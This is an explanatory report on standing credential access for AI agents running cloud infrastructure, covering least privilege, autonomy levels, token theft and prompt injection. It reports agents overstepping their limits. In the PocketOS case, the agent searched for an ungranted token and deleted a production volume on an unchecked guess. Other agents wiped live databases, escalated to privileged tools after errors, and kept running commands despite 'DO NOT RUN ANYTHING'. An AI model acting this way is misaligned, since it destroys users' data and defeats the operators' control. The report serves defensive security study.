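# Standing Access to Infrastructure Credentials for AI Agents, and Its Alternatives

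## What standing access means for an agent that runs infrastructure

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Engineering teams now use agents on live infrastructure to deploy software, diagnose outages, restart services and change databases. Much of that infrastructure runs on cloud platforms such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, which rent out servers and databases and take instructions over the network. Before restarting a server, for example, a platform verifies who sent the request and checks that the sender is allowed to restart that server.

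Somebody must give the agent a credential and decide how long it stays valid. The easy choice is to hand over a key once and leave it in place. This is *standing access*, meaning a credential or permission that stays usable whether or not a task needs it. It lets the agent deal with an outage at three in the morning without waking anyone, but it also lets the agent use the key when nothing is wrong. The question is whether an agent should ever have standing access.

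### One command, from the model to the cloud and back

An agent consists of a model, a set of tools and a loop that joins them. The model takes in text and produces text. A tool is an operation that the surrounding software can perform, such as reading a log or running a command. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, explains that the model emits a structured request but runs nothing itself. Other code executes the request, and the result goes back into the conversation.

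Suppose a web service has slowed down because it is short of memory. Microsoft uses this example for its Azure SRE Agent, a commercial agent that looks after services on Azure. In a typical agent, software running in a loop sends the model a report of the problem and a description of each tool. The model requests the memory figures and gets them back as text. It then sends another request, naming a restart tool and the service to restart. This request does not itself affect the service. The software reads it and runs the tool, which is often the command-line program that the cloud company supplies to human engineers. That program finds a credential, uses it to authenticate a network request, and sends the request to the platform's application programming interface (API), where the platform accepts instructions from software. The platform checks the credential and what its holder may do, restarts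 the service, and reports success. The model receives the report as text, and the loop continues.

The credential is stored in the system around the model, so the model need never see it. According to AWS, its command-line program looks for credentials in a fixed order: options typed with the command, then environment variables (settings that a running program can read), then various roles and configuration files. Whoever runs the command therefore does not have to say where the key is.

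An agent can do harm even when the key is hidden from the model. Hiding the key stops the model from printing it, but not from using it through a tool. For example, a database will be deleted if the model requests the deletion, the tool can run the command, and the credential that the tool picks up permits it.

### Credentials, permissions and bearer tokens

A *credential* is a secret or cryptographic proof, such as a password, key or token, that a system accepts as evidence of who is calling. A *permission* is what the system allows that caller to do once identified. Systems treat failures of the two differently, though people often confuse them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), a standard for access tokens on the web, assigns one error code to an expired or revoked token and another to a valid token whose privileges do not cover the request. A new token of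 the same kind fixes the first error, but the second persists until someone grants more permission.

Jones and Hardt also define the *bearer token*, which gives the same access to anyone who has it, without requiring them to prove that they hold a matching cryptographic key. The client sends the token in a request header, and the server accepts it.

Many services issue their callers a static API key, a fixed string that works for anyone who holds it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the service therefore cannot tell the intended agent from a compromised machine that holds the same key. It also cannot tell a call that the agent's owner wanted from one that an attacker talked the agent into, because both arrive with a valid key.

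### Three situations that look alike

Old keys that nobody has replaced are only part of standing access, though discussions often treat them as all of it. With these keys, the credential itself is long-lived. AWS still lets customers create long-term credentials for a user, but lists them as "not recommended" because they don't expire. A copy made in March still works in October unless an administrator notices and revokes the key.

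An administrator can attach a role, which is a named set of permissions, to a server on AWS. AWS then makes temporary credentials for that role available to any code running on the server, and the AWS command-line program retrieves them automatically, so there is no long-lived key to steal. Azure SRE Agent works similarly. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, Azure creates a managed identity alongside each agent, and the customer has no secrets to look after. In both cases, the running program has a *workload identity*, which the platform gives it and which it proves by where and how it runs.

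An agent with short-lived credentials still has standing access, because it can request a new credential whenever it needs one, for as long as the role remains attached. The sample response in Jones and Hardt has this structure. It pairs an access token that expires after 3,600 seconds with a refresh token, which the client can exchange for a new access token. Short-lived credentials protect well against a thief who copies a key and uses it elsewhere, but they do little against an agent that misuses its own access, because the agent can always get another.

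The remaining situation involves a *reachable credential*, one that nobody gave the agent but that it can find and use. For example, an engineer leaves a cloud key in a file and later starts a coding agent on the same machine with permission to run commands. The agent can read the file and use the key. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, adds some less obvious examples: one-time passwords that arrive by email and session tokens that the agent comes across. An agent with access to a mailbox may therefore be able to get into other systems even though nobody decided that it should.

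*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's *effective authority* as everything it can cause its deployment to do, directly or through any credential or tool server within its reach. This covers all of these kinds of access, so an organisation can't learn what its agent can do from the assigned permissions alone. It also has to know which other credentials and tool servers the agent can reach. Each kind of access needs a different remedy. An expiry date limits a long-lived key, but a lasting permission remains until someone withdraws the role. A forgotten key in a file requires either searching the machine or running the agent on one that stores no credentials.

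### Least privilege, complete mediation and blast radius

The standard objection to standing access dates from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Two of them apply directly to agents.

*Least privilege* holds that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They also point out that it shortens any later investigation, since fewer programs could have misused a given privilege. Because the wording ties privilege to a job, the principle limits how long a program keeps its rights as well as how many it has, though readers usually think only of the number. By this standard, a permission that was necessary for an afternoon task is excessive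 if it persists overnight, when there is no task.

Overly broad access is a problem by itself. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, a site where developers store code in repositories, using an older kind of access token. When the user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, the job needs two read-only tools. The token gives the agent about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and they work in every repository the user can access.

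Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *complete mediation* is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". They were suspicious of designs that save time by reusing an earlier decision, because authority can change in the meantime. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes the same fault in agents. If a system evaluates permissions only once, at start-up, an attacker who gets in later can exploit the stale "allow" decision. In the guidance's hypothetical example, an attacker compromises a scheduling component in a customer-support agent, and the agent keeps calling account-management functions based on cached permission decisions.

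A system that checks every call against a list of permissions that is far too long satisfies complete mediation but fails least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder thought both principles worked best as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to review the design and see whether the trouble matters. By that standard, standing access is easier to justify when somebody has examined it and found it tolerable.

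An identity's *blast radius* is everything that can be damaged or disclosed if the identity errs or an attacker takes it over. It depends on what the identity can reach. Microsoft lets customers give Azure SRE Agent write access to a single resource, a group of resources, or a whole subscription (the account-level container for a customer's resources), but recommends subscription-wide access only for development and testing. The product also blocks delete and remove operations. Narrower access and blocked deletions both shrink the blast radius, but an expiry time does not. A credential that covers the whole subscription for fifteen minutes has the same blast radius during that time as a permanent one, and fifteen minutes is long enough to delete a database.

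### Five levels of autonomy

How much an agent may do without a person is a further choice. Five levels cover most deployments.

1. *Read only.* The agent reads logs, measurements and configuration, and changes nothing.
2. *Propose changes.* The agent drafts a plan, a command or an edit to a configuration file. A person or another system carries it out.
3. *Act after approval.* The agent drafts a change, a person approves it, and the agent executes it.
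4. *Act alone within fixed limits.* The agent executes changes without asking, inside boundaries that something other than the model enforces, such as one group of servers and no deletions.
5. *Act alone with broad rights.* The agent executes whatever it chooses across a whole account, and only its instructions and the model's judgement narrow the choice.

An agent that acts after approval needs write permission, whereas one that only proposes changes never does, because somebody else makes them. The two can look the same to the engineer who reads the proposal. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* describes a workflow in which the agent drafts a fix but cannot execute it until an administrator approves. The agent then executes the fix using either its own identity or authority borrowed from the administrator.

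A single product can operate at several levels at once. In review mode, Microsoft's agent shows Approve and Deny buttons for operations on Azure infrastructure, but it sends emails and posts to the Teams chat service without approval unless the customer adds further controls. It therefore makes more sense to assign a level to each type of action, such as restarting servers, than to the agent as a whole.

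### Autonomy and duration are separate choices

None of the five levels determines how long access lasts. In Azure SRE Agent, for example, Microsoft separates run modes, which determine whether the agent asks before acting, from permissions, which determine what it can reach. Both must allow an action before the agent can take it.

An agent can require approval to act and still have standing permission. If a customer chooses what Microsoft calls the Privileged level, the agent's identity gets lasting roles that can modify resources. In review mode, the agent asks an administrator before it restarts a service. This approval is a step in the agent product's workflow and doesn't grant any permissions. The agent already has the roles it needs and keeps them afterwards.

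The agent can perform the same restart with approval, without standing write permission. At the Reader level, it cannot restart anything under its own identity. It asks an administrator for authorisation, uses that person's permissions for the one operation, and does not keep them afterwards.

An agent can also act alone with standing permission. In autonomous mode, an agent at the Privileged level restarts a slow service and reports afterwards. A team can switch from review mode to autonomous mode by changing one setting, which gives the agent more freedom without changing its roles or permissions. Microsoft suggests watching the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, then switching the cases that the team consistently approves to autonomous mode.

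An agent can also act alone with temporary access. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a research design, gives agents no standing write credentials. It automatically issues short-lived ones, each valid for a single transaction, so no person has to be available when an agent needs access. The design builds on *zero standing privilege*, an arrangement in which no identity keeps privileged permissions between tasks.

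Standing access usually carries the least risk when the agent is read-only, although the agent can still disclose what it reads. An agent labeled read-only may also be able to make some changes. According to Microsoft, every Azure SRE Agent, even at the Reader level, receives a role that covers the whole subscription and lets the agent close alerts and update monitoring settings. The agent could therefore silence an alarm about a server, even though this role doesn't let it restart the server.

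### What changes when the holder is not a script

Standing access is much older than AI agents. A nightly backup runs when nobody is there to type a password, so an administrator creates a *service account*, an account for the program itself, and stores its key where the program can read it. Deployment scripts also came to hold keys, because a build server that publishes new versions of an application needs rights over the production system whenever a developer finishes a change. Surapani and colleagues note that enterprises already had long experience with service accounts, bots and other non-human identities when agents arrived.

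Excess permissions on a conventional service account have been tolerable because the account runs a stable program against predefined resources, and an engineer can read the program to see which calls it will make. If a deployment account has permission to delete databases but its script contains no command to do so, the permission goes unused unless somebody steals the key or edits the script.

A great deal of excess privilege accumulated on these terms, well before anyone connected a language model to a cloud account. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which identities across several clouds used only 1% of their permissions, and another study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automation scripts attached to code) had more privilege than they needed. The 1% figure calls for more caution than the workflow figure, because it comes from a vendor and because an unused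 permission may still be necessary. The right to restore a backup, for example, may go unused for years and then become essential.

Agents inherit these permissions, but no script fixes in advance what they will do with them. Parkinson and colleagues observe that excess authority has persisted because those who hold it mostly never exercise it. That describes a backup program well but an agent poorly, because an agent composes its calls as it goes and can make any call that its tools and permissions allow. In a test of 544 scenarios that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 agents chose a more privileged tool than the task required in over 30% of cases. Choosing such a tool is not the same as doing damage with it, but the result is evidence against assuming that agents will leave spare authority unused. Without a script to constrain an agent, permissions may be the only firm limit on what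 it does.

Surapani and colleagues add that an agent can gain new abilities without any change to its code. For example, an agent approved to read calendars can send email once someone connects a new tool. The agent may also pass parts of a task to sub-agents that have their own credentials. And an attacker can use outside text that the agent reads to turn it into a *confused deputy*, a program that uses its legitimate authority for someone who has none.

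Teams grant agents standing access mainly because nobody can list in advance what a general-purpose agent will need, and not out of simple carelessness. That unpredictability also makes the access dangerous. The coding assistant on GitHub, for example, could have summarised a repository's issues with a token that could only read that repository. But the user's next task is to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the task after that may involve another repository. A narrow grant keeps failing as the tasks change, so teams issue a broad, lasting one.

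## How an agent's own mistakes turn access into damage

An agent can badly damage a production system with no attacker involved. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle records for car rental businesses. The agent ran into an obstacle during routine work, searched for a credential, and used one that nobody had given it for the job.

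Both sides published accounts, which makes the case easier to check than most. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about thirty hours after the deletion, when he still did not know whether he would get the data back. After Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, had recovered the data, Mahmoud Abdelwahab responded on its behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

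### One deletion in nine seconds

Crane was running Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system where engineers try out changes before customers see them. When it hit what Crane calls a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the unit of storage that holds a database's files, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

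The deletion required a Railway token, so the agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach a service. He says he did not know it could do anything else.

The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, containing the token, the operation name (`volumeDelete`) and the volume's identifier. Railway accepted the token, as it would have from a deployment script, and immediately deleted the volume, which held production data. By Crane's count, this took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to step in.

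When Crane asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system went on billing some newer customers who were no longer in the database. On 27 April he posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was safe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The damage was therefore roughly three days of disruption and a lot of manual repair. Accounts that rely only on Crane's first post wrongly describe a permanent loss.

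### What happened to the backups

Crane and Abdelwahab agree on the sequence of events but describe the backups differently. Crane says Railway stores a volume's backups in the volume itself, so one call removed the data and every recent copy. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not the customer has set up any backups. He says the old API operation extended the deletion to the customer's backups, which made them look unavailable in Railway's dashboard.

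Railway's own documentation supports Crane's account of what a customer could count on. Railway's *Backups* lists among its caveats that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. In its guide to Postgres, a widely used database, Railway adds that these backups protect against mistakes in the data but not against deletion of the volume. The weakness was publicly known months before the incident, when a customer, tlonny, wrote on Railway's forum in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* that he often wiped test volumes and dreaded accidentally wiping production, only to find the backups gone too.

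The two accounts are compatible. The backups that Crane could see and restore disappeared with the volume, but Railway had another way to recover the data. Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used. During an outage, a copy that only the hosting company can reach is much less useful to a customer than one the customer can restore, and Crane waited more than thirty hours without learning whether Railway had a copy.

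### Railway's four kinds of token

Crane also complained that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it carries unlimited rights. That is too strong. An edition of Railway's *Public API Reference* from before the incident already offered narrower tokens for a team or for a single project. Abdelwahab describes four layers of access, and Railway's *Public API* sets out what each one is for:

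| Credential | What it reaches | Railway's suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can reach, in every workspace | Personal scripts, local development |
| Workspace token | All resources in one workspace | Team deployment pipelines, shared automation |
| Project token | One environment in one project | Deployments, automation for one service |
| OAuth token | Whatever the user approves on a consent screen | Outside applications acting for a user |

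Crane's token was an account token, the broadest of the four. Abdelwahab accepts part of the blame. He writes that the narrower token existed, but that Railway's token-creation process did not make clear which kind to pick, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. Users now get an account token by selecting "No workspace" from a menu, which someone in a hurry could easily mistake for the option with less access.

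Other customers also had trouble with the distinction. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, jjao could not get a workspace token to do what he wanted. Someone replied that he needed an account token, and he answered that he had not known the two were different. His case also shows why broad tokens spread. When a narrow token fails and a broad one works, the developer uses the broad one and continues working.

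Railway recommends account tokens for local development, so its most powerful token tends to be stored on a developer's own machine, where coding agents also run. The company now tells developers to choose the narrowest token that does the job.

A narrower version of Crane's complaint still holds. Account, workspace and project tokens differ in where they work, but Railway does not describe any of them as limited to particular operations. Crane needed a token that could only edit domains. A project token for the production environment would have kept the agent out of his other projects, but nothing in Railway's description suggests that it would have stopped the agent from deleting a production volume.

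### From an obstacle to an outage

The deletion depended on five conditions, all of them common.

When a conventional script meets a credential that does not work, it usually stops with an error for an engineer to look at later. An agent can try something else, and teams want it to do so during an outage, when the obvious fix has failed and nobody is awake. The PocketOS incident began with the same behaviour, when the agent hit a mismatch in staging and went on to search for tokens.

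The search succeeded because the machine held a credential the agent could read. Crane had stored the token in a file for his own use, and nobody had decided to give the agent permission to run `volumeDelete`. The token also gave standing access. If it had expired after the last domain change, the agent could not have used it.

The agent's wrong guess caused damage because the token's scope was wider than its purpose. The agent had assumed that the deletion would affect only staging. If the token had been limited to staging, Railway would have rejected a request against production. With an account token, production was safe only if the agent knew which environment the volume belonged to, and it had not checked.

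Railway's API then carried out the request without asking for confirmation. Abdelwahab explains that deployment scripts had always relied on Railway performing an operation when an authenticated caller requested it. The same deletion made in the dashboard took effect only after 48 hours, but the API had no such delay. Railway has since added the delay to the API.

Finally, the backups were lost along with the data. Had they survived, the incident would have been embarrassing but brief, because Crane could have restored the previous day's copy before the rental counters opened.

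Abdelwahab attributes much of the incident to the agent. He argues that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, that this interpretation can drift, and that the agent has no real sense of how much damage an action could do. He says a person who makes a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going. This fits what happened, but it overstates how careful people are, since engineers have also deleted the wrong volume. The agent's behavior was only one of the five conditions. Crane or Railway had set up the other four before the agent started work, and either could have changed them without knowing anything about language models.

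### Deletions with access the developer had granted

The PocketOS agent had to go looking for its key. In other cases, the developer had opened the door.

The *Prisma* entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms from AI, describes one such case from 28 July 2026. A developer had asked an agent running Claude Opus 5 to repair a personal project with a live database hosted on Supabase. The agent was working on its own to repair the database's schema, the definition of its tables and columns. It used Prisma, a toolkit for managing the structure of databases, to run a command that compares two versions of a schema. To make the comparison, Prisma can use a *shadow database*, a disposable database that it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most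 of the content.

This developer had granted the agent access to production. *What Happens When You Let an AI Touch Production* (2026), an article from the security company Secure.com, describes what appears to be the same case and adds that the access was broad and that the agent had instructions to run whatever commands it needed. The story rests on the account of the developer, a Reddit user, and Secure.com sells protection against this kind of accident. But the technical mistake is specific enough to be credible, and it is easy to make because a command for comparing schemas sounds as though it only reads data.

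In a case from March 2026, Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build a new website on production infrastructure that his course platform also used. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the agent created duplicate resources by mistake and, while trying to remove them, deleted the platform's entire production database. AWS restored the data within about a day. Here too, the agent was cleaning up a small problem, and Grigorev himself had set it to work where a mistake could affect production.

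Neither account suggests that the agent searched for a credential. Removing every stray token from a developer's machine would reduce the risk of a repeat of PocketOS, but would still leave the developer exposed to these two accidents. The Supabase case is the hardest to address through least privilege, because the agent's permissions roughly matched its task. An agent that repairs a schema needs permission to alter tables, and often to drop them, but this one used that permission on the wrong database. Restricting the operations it could perform would have done little to prevent this, and giving it a copy of the database to work on would have been much more effective.

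### Why incident reports give no failure rate

Such cases don't show how likely an agent with production access is to delete something. Successful runs leave almost no public trace, because engineers have little reason to post about an agent that restarted a service correctly. Calculating a rate from the three deletions would require knowing how many agents held similar access and how many tasks they completed.

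Some incidents are also never reported. A company that loses data and quietly restores it has good reason to say nothing, and an agent that deletes a forgotten test server may go unnoticed. The published cases lean towards dramatic losses, small firms and individuals who write about their work online. They also don't compare agents with people, who make mistakes too; the customer who feared for his production backups was worried about making an error himself.

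The reports are still good evidence of how an agent's mistakes can cause damage. The PocketOS accounts establish that an agent can find a token and use it to destroy live data, even with no instruction to delete anything and no attacker behind it. Determining whether this happens often enough to outweigh the benefits of standing access requires tests that count successes as well as failures.

### Testing how agents choose between tools

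The best available test measures a narrower behaviour, choosing a powerful tool when a weaker one would do. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces this simulated test, ToolPrivBench, which is the source of the 544 scenarios that Parkinson and colleagues cite.

Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools. Three are standard tools, and three carry more privilege, for example by using administrator rights, skipping validation or touching more data than necessary. Any of the six can complete the task alone. Two language models and then human reviewers checked this, since using a powerful tool would be justified if the weaker ones could not do the job. In one scenario, a user wants a higher request limit for a service in staging. The agent can patch the staging deployment or use an administrative override that bypasses the usual checks. A small model,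 Qwen3-4B, chose the override as its first action.

In the test, the first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance, but a second call succeeds. The powerful tools work every time. The agent has five turns. Yang and colleagues count a scenario as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before it has tried all the standard ones.

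Six of the 11 models exceeded 30% on this measure. Rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with GPT-5.2 at 9.7%. Infrastructure tasks produced some of the highest figures, including 46.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2. Yang and colleagues suspect that troubleshooting makes a high-privilege operation look like a legitimate response to failure.

Most premature use of powerful tools was a reaction to errors. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool too early in 53 scenarios, 5 times as its first move, 13 times after trying one standard tool and 35 times after trying two. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran all 544 scenarios on eight models and removed the errors for three of them to test this effect. Two Qwen3 models used a powerful tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of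 scenarios without errors, but escalated prematurely in 56.6% and 63.4% with them. Errors did not affect the third model, Llama-3.1-8B. The pattern in the Qwen3 models resembles the PocketOS sequence, in which nothing went wrong until a credential failed.

The headline figure of 6 in 11 counts models that passed a threshold, and such a count can shift a good deal between runs. The rerun covered four of those six models, and two of them fell well below 30%, DeepSeek-v3.2 from 31.8% to 18.6% and Llama-3.1-8B from 55.9% to 12.9%. Differences in tool order and in how providers serve the models may explain part of the gap. The larger models ranked broadly the same in both runs.

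In another respect, the figure understates how often agents escalate unnecessarily. It leaves out cases where an agent tries each standard tool once, gets three temporary errors and then escalates to a powerful tool, even though a retry would have worked. When Parkinson and colleagues counted every use of a powerful tool, the rate for Kimi K2.5 rose from 18.0% to 87.3%.

Neither version of the test measures damage. The tools were imaginary, the agents had only a handful of interchangeable options, and the standard tools failed by design, so the rates describe behaviour under those conditions, not in ordinary work. Neither version tested Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Opus 5, the models in the PocketOS and Supabase cases. The agents also choose from a menu, so the test leaves out the step that mattered most at PocketOS, which was searching a disk for a key.

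### Why written instructions did not stop the agent

According to Crane, PocketOS had given its agent explicit safety rules in the project, and Cursor's own instructions to the model also warned against destructive actions. After the deletion, the agent listed the rules it had broken, including one against guessing and one against destructive commands that the user had not requested.

This reply is good evidence that the rules were in the model's context, but it doesn't reliably show why the model chose to delete the volume. The model wrote the explanation afterwards, in answer to a question, and may simply have produced a plausible account. Crane gives the reply too much weight by treating it as a confession.

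The wording of the rules was part of the problem. The rule against destructive commands, as the agent quoted it, concerned git, the program developers use to track versions of their code. Deleting a volume through Railway's API is far worse than anything that rule prohibited, but it isn't a git command. Any list of forbidden actions will have similar gaps.

Better wording would not have fixed the main weakness. A rule in a prompt can influence which request the model produces, but not what happens to the request afterwards. Railway checked the token and had no knowledge of PocketOS's rules. Crane rightly calls such prompts advisory and argues that enforcement belongs in the API and the token system. He also recounts an earlier case, from December 2025, in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the order but kept running commands. A member of Cursor's team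 attributed this to a bug in the feature that should have blocked them. With that feature broken, the written order was the only remaining safeguard.

Instructions do change behaviour on average, and the rerun shows by how much. One version of the prompt told the model to follow the principle of least privilege, to avoid elevated tools unless it had to use them, and to retry at the same level after a failure. Another version added a label to each tool stating how much privilege it carried. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which five of the models used a powerful tool at any point:

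| Model | No instruction | Instruction | Instruction and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9 | 67.3 | 51.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3 | 69.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2 | 53.5 | 39.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

For GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the improvement is large, so the instruction is well worth writing. But a barrier has to hold every time, and even a low failure rate per task adds up when access is permanent. Suppose an agent chooses more power than it needs in 2% of the tasks where something fails, and that the tasks are independent. Over 100 such tasks, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The 2% comes from an artificial test and most such choices would do no harm, so the 87% is not a forecast of deletions.

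Training reduces the problem more than prompting does, but doesn't eliminate it. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer weaker tools and tolerate temporary errors, and its rate of premature escalation fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. They also gave two other small models ordinary safety training, which teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. Both became much better at refusing, but the rate of over-privileged choices fell only slightly in one, from 68.8% to 62.5%, and rose in the other, from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense, since the user in these scenarios asks for an ordinary job and the agent picks a needlessly dangerous way to do it.

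Caution can also leave tasks unfinished. Without the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of the scenarios in the rerun. It typically tried each standard tool once, received three temporary errors, then stopped and reported the failure, often noting that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools. Responding this way to the credential mismatch at PocketOS would have saved the database, but during an overnight outage it would leave the service down until someone was awake to fix it.

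## How attackers use the access an agent holds

Nobody attacked PocketOS, but an attacker could have used the same token to do the same damage. One way is *theft*, in which the attacker copies the credential and uses it from somewhere else, without the agent. Another is *hijacking*, in which the attacker plants text where the agent will read it, and the agent makes the harmful call with its own valid key, so the attacker never needs to see the credential.

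An attacker can steal an agent's credential or hijack the agent with planted instructions, and in both cases does harm with a valid credential. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) treats the two attacks separately because a defence against one can be useless against the other. If a platform accepts a token only from the agent's own machine, a thief elsewhere cannot use it, but a hijacked agent passes the check because its calls come from the right machine. Similarly, a model that ignores every planted instruction does nothing to protect a key that someone has copied from a disk.

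### Where agent credentials leak

Configuration files and source code are the most familiar places to find credentials. The PocketOS token was in a file, and anyone who gets into a developer's laptop or code repository can search it for strings that look like keys. Attackers automate this search with the same free programs that defenders use to find their own mistakes. Environment variables are no safer once an attacker can run code on the machine.

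Logs and support tickets leak keys because people paste things into them. A customer whose setup has stopped working may copy a whole log into a ticket, including the token the failing program used.

Attackers can also steal keys from a newer place, the model's context, which is all the text it receives as input. If the agent opens a file that contains a key, the key becomes part of that text. The model can then repeat it in an answer or in a call to an outside address, so an attacker can steal the key by hijacking the agent. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that, in tests, it tricked models from the Chinese company DeepSeek into sending out users' login credentials.

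Each copy of a credential also gives attackers another place to steal it. Dantuluri and Sundi describe a common arrangement in which a main agent receives one broad bearer token and passes it unchanged to its sub-agents and tools. An attacker can then get the token by breaking into only the weakest of them. Third-party integrations carry the same risk, since an outside company holds tokens for all of its customers. One such integration led to a very large theft in August 2025.

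### The Salesloft Drift theft

Salesloft sells Drift, a chat agent that businesses put on their websites. Drift also connects to Salesforce, where many of those businesses keep customer records and support cases. To allow this, each business had granted Drift OAuth tokens, which Drift kept even when no visitor was chatting. Salesloft therefore had standing access to the records of hundreds of companies.

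Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises an investigation by Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm. Between March and June 2025, the attacker got into Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code and used GitHub access tokens to look for secrets. That access led to Drift's AWS environment, where the attacker took the OAuth tokens that customers had granted.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thefts from Salesforce took place between 8 August and at least 18 August. Tokens for Salesloft Drift let the attacker query support cases, accounts, users and sales opportunities. Tokens for a related product, Drift Email, also let the attacker read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesforce answered the queries because the tokens were valid, not because of a flaw in Salesforce itself.

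On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active token for Drift. The attacker had also taken refresh tokens, so the theft would not have ended when an access token expired. Salesloft's alert that day asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out, did not mention the stolen tokens.

Cloudflare (2025), a victim that runs network and security services for websites, published an unusually detailed timeline. It found that the attacker had logged into its Salesforce account with Drift's credential on 12 August. Over the next few days the attacker counted the records and looked up Salesforce's request limits. On 17 August the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the job to hide the export. Cloudflare learned of the attack on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it.

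Estimates of the number of victims vary widely. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, and Cloudflare's estimate is "hundreds". In September, The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed an impact. Google's figure includes organisations whose data the attacker may never have taken, while 22 is a minimum because it leaves out companies that had not noticed an impact or had chosen not to disclose it.

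Larsen and colleagues judge that the attacker chiefly wanted more credentials, not the customer records themselves. They saw the attacker search the stolen data for AWS access keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put secrets in support cases, but when it searched the stolen text, it found 104 of its own API tokens. It saw no suspicious use of them and replaced them all. The chatbot's access to sales records could have given the attacker access to infrastructure, because people had left long-lived keys in those records.

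Drift was an AI product, but its language model had no role in the theft, so the theft is not evidence of how easily models can be fooled. The attacker would have found the same kind of tokens at any vendor that connected to Salesforce in this way. According to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*, attackers stole and reused tokens through another vendor, Gainsight, from late October 2025. VPNCentral's *Salesforce Disables Klue Battlecards App After OAuth Token Abuse* describes a further case involving Klue. The Drift theft is therefore strong evidence about the risk of standing credentials held by third parties.

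The Salesloft incident is also good evidence that a simple defence works against stolen tokens. Okta, which sells login software, also had a Drift token stolen. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident*, the attacker tried the token and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Okta's security chief told CyberScoop that a stronger measure, called Demonstrating Proof of Possession, could have prevented the whole affair. It makes a token work only for the client that received it, so a copy is useless. Neither measure would stop a hijacked agent, because the agent connects from an approved address and is the client that received the token.

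### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

*Prompt injection* means placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It works because, as CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains, agents generally combine the developer's instructions and the task data into one input without clearly separating them. For example, an agent asked to summarise an email receives the email in the same stream of text as the instruction to summarise it.

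The underlying fault predates language models. Norm Hardy named it the confused deputy in 1988, and the usual illustration is a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler has permission to write to a billing file, where it records each customer's usage. A customer who does not have that permission tells the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name. The compiler overwrites the bills because it does not check whether it is using its own permission or the customer's.

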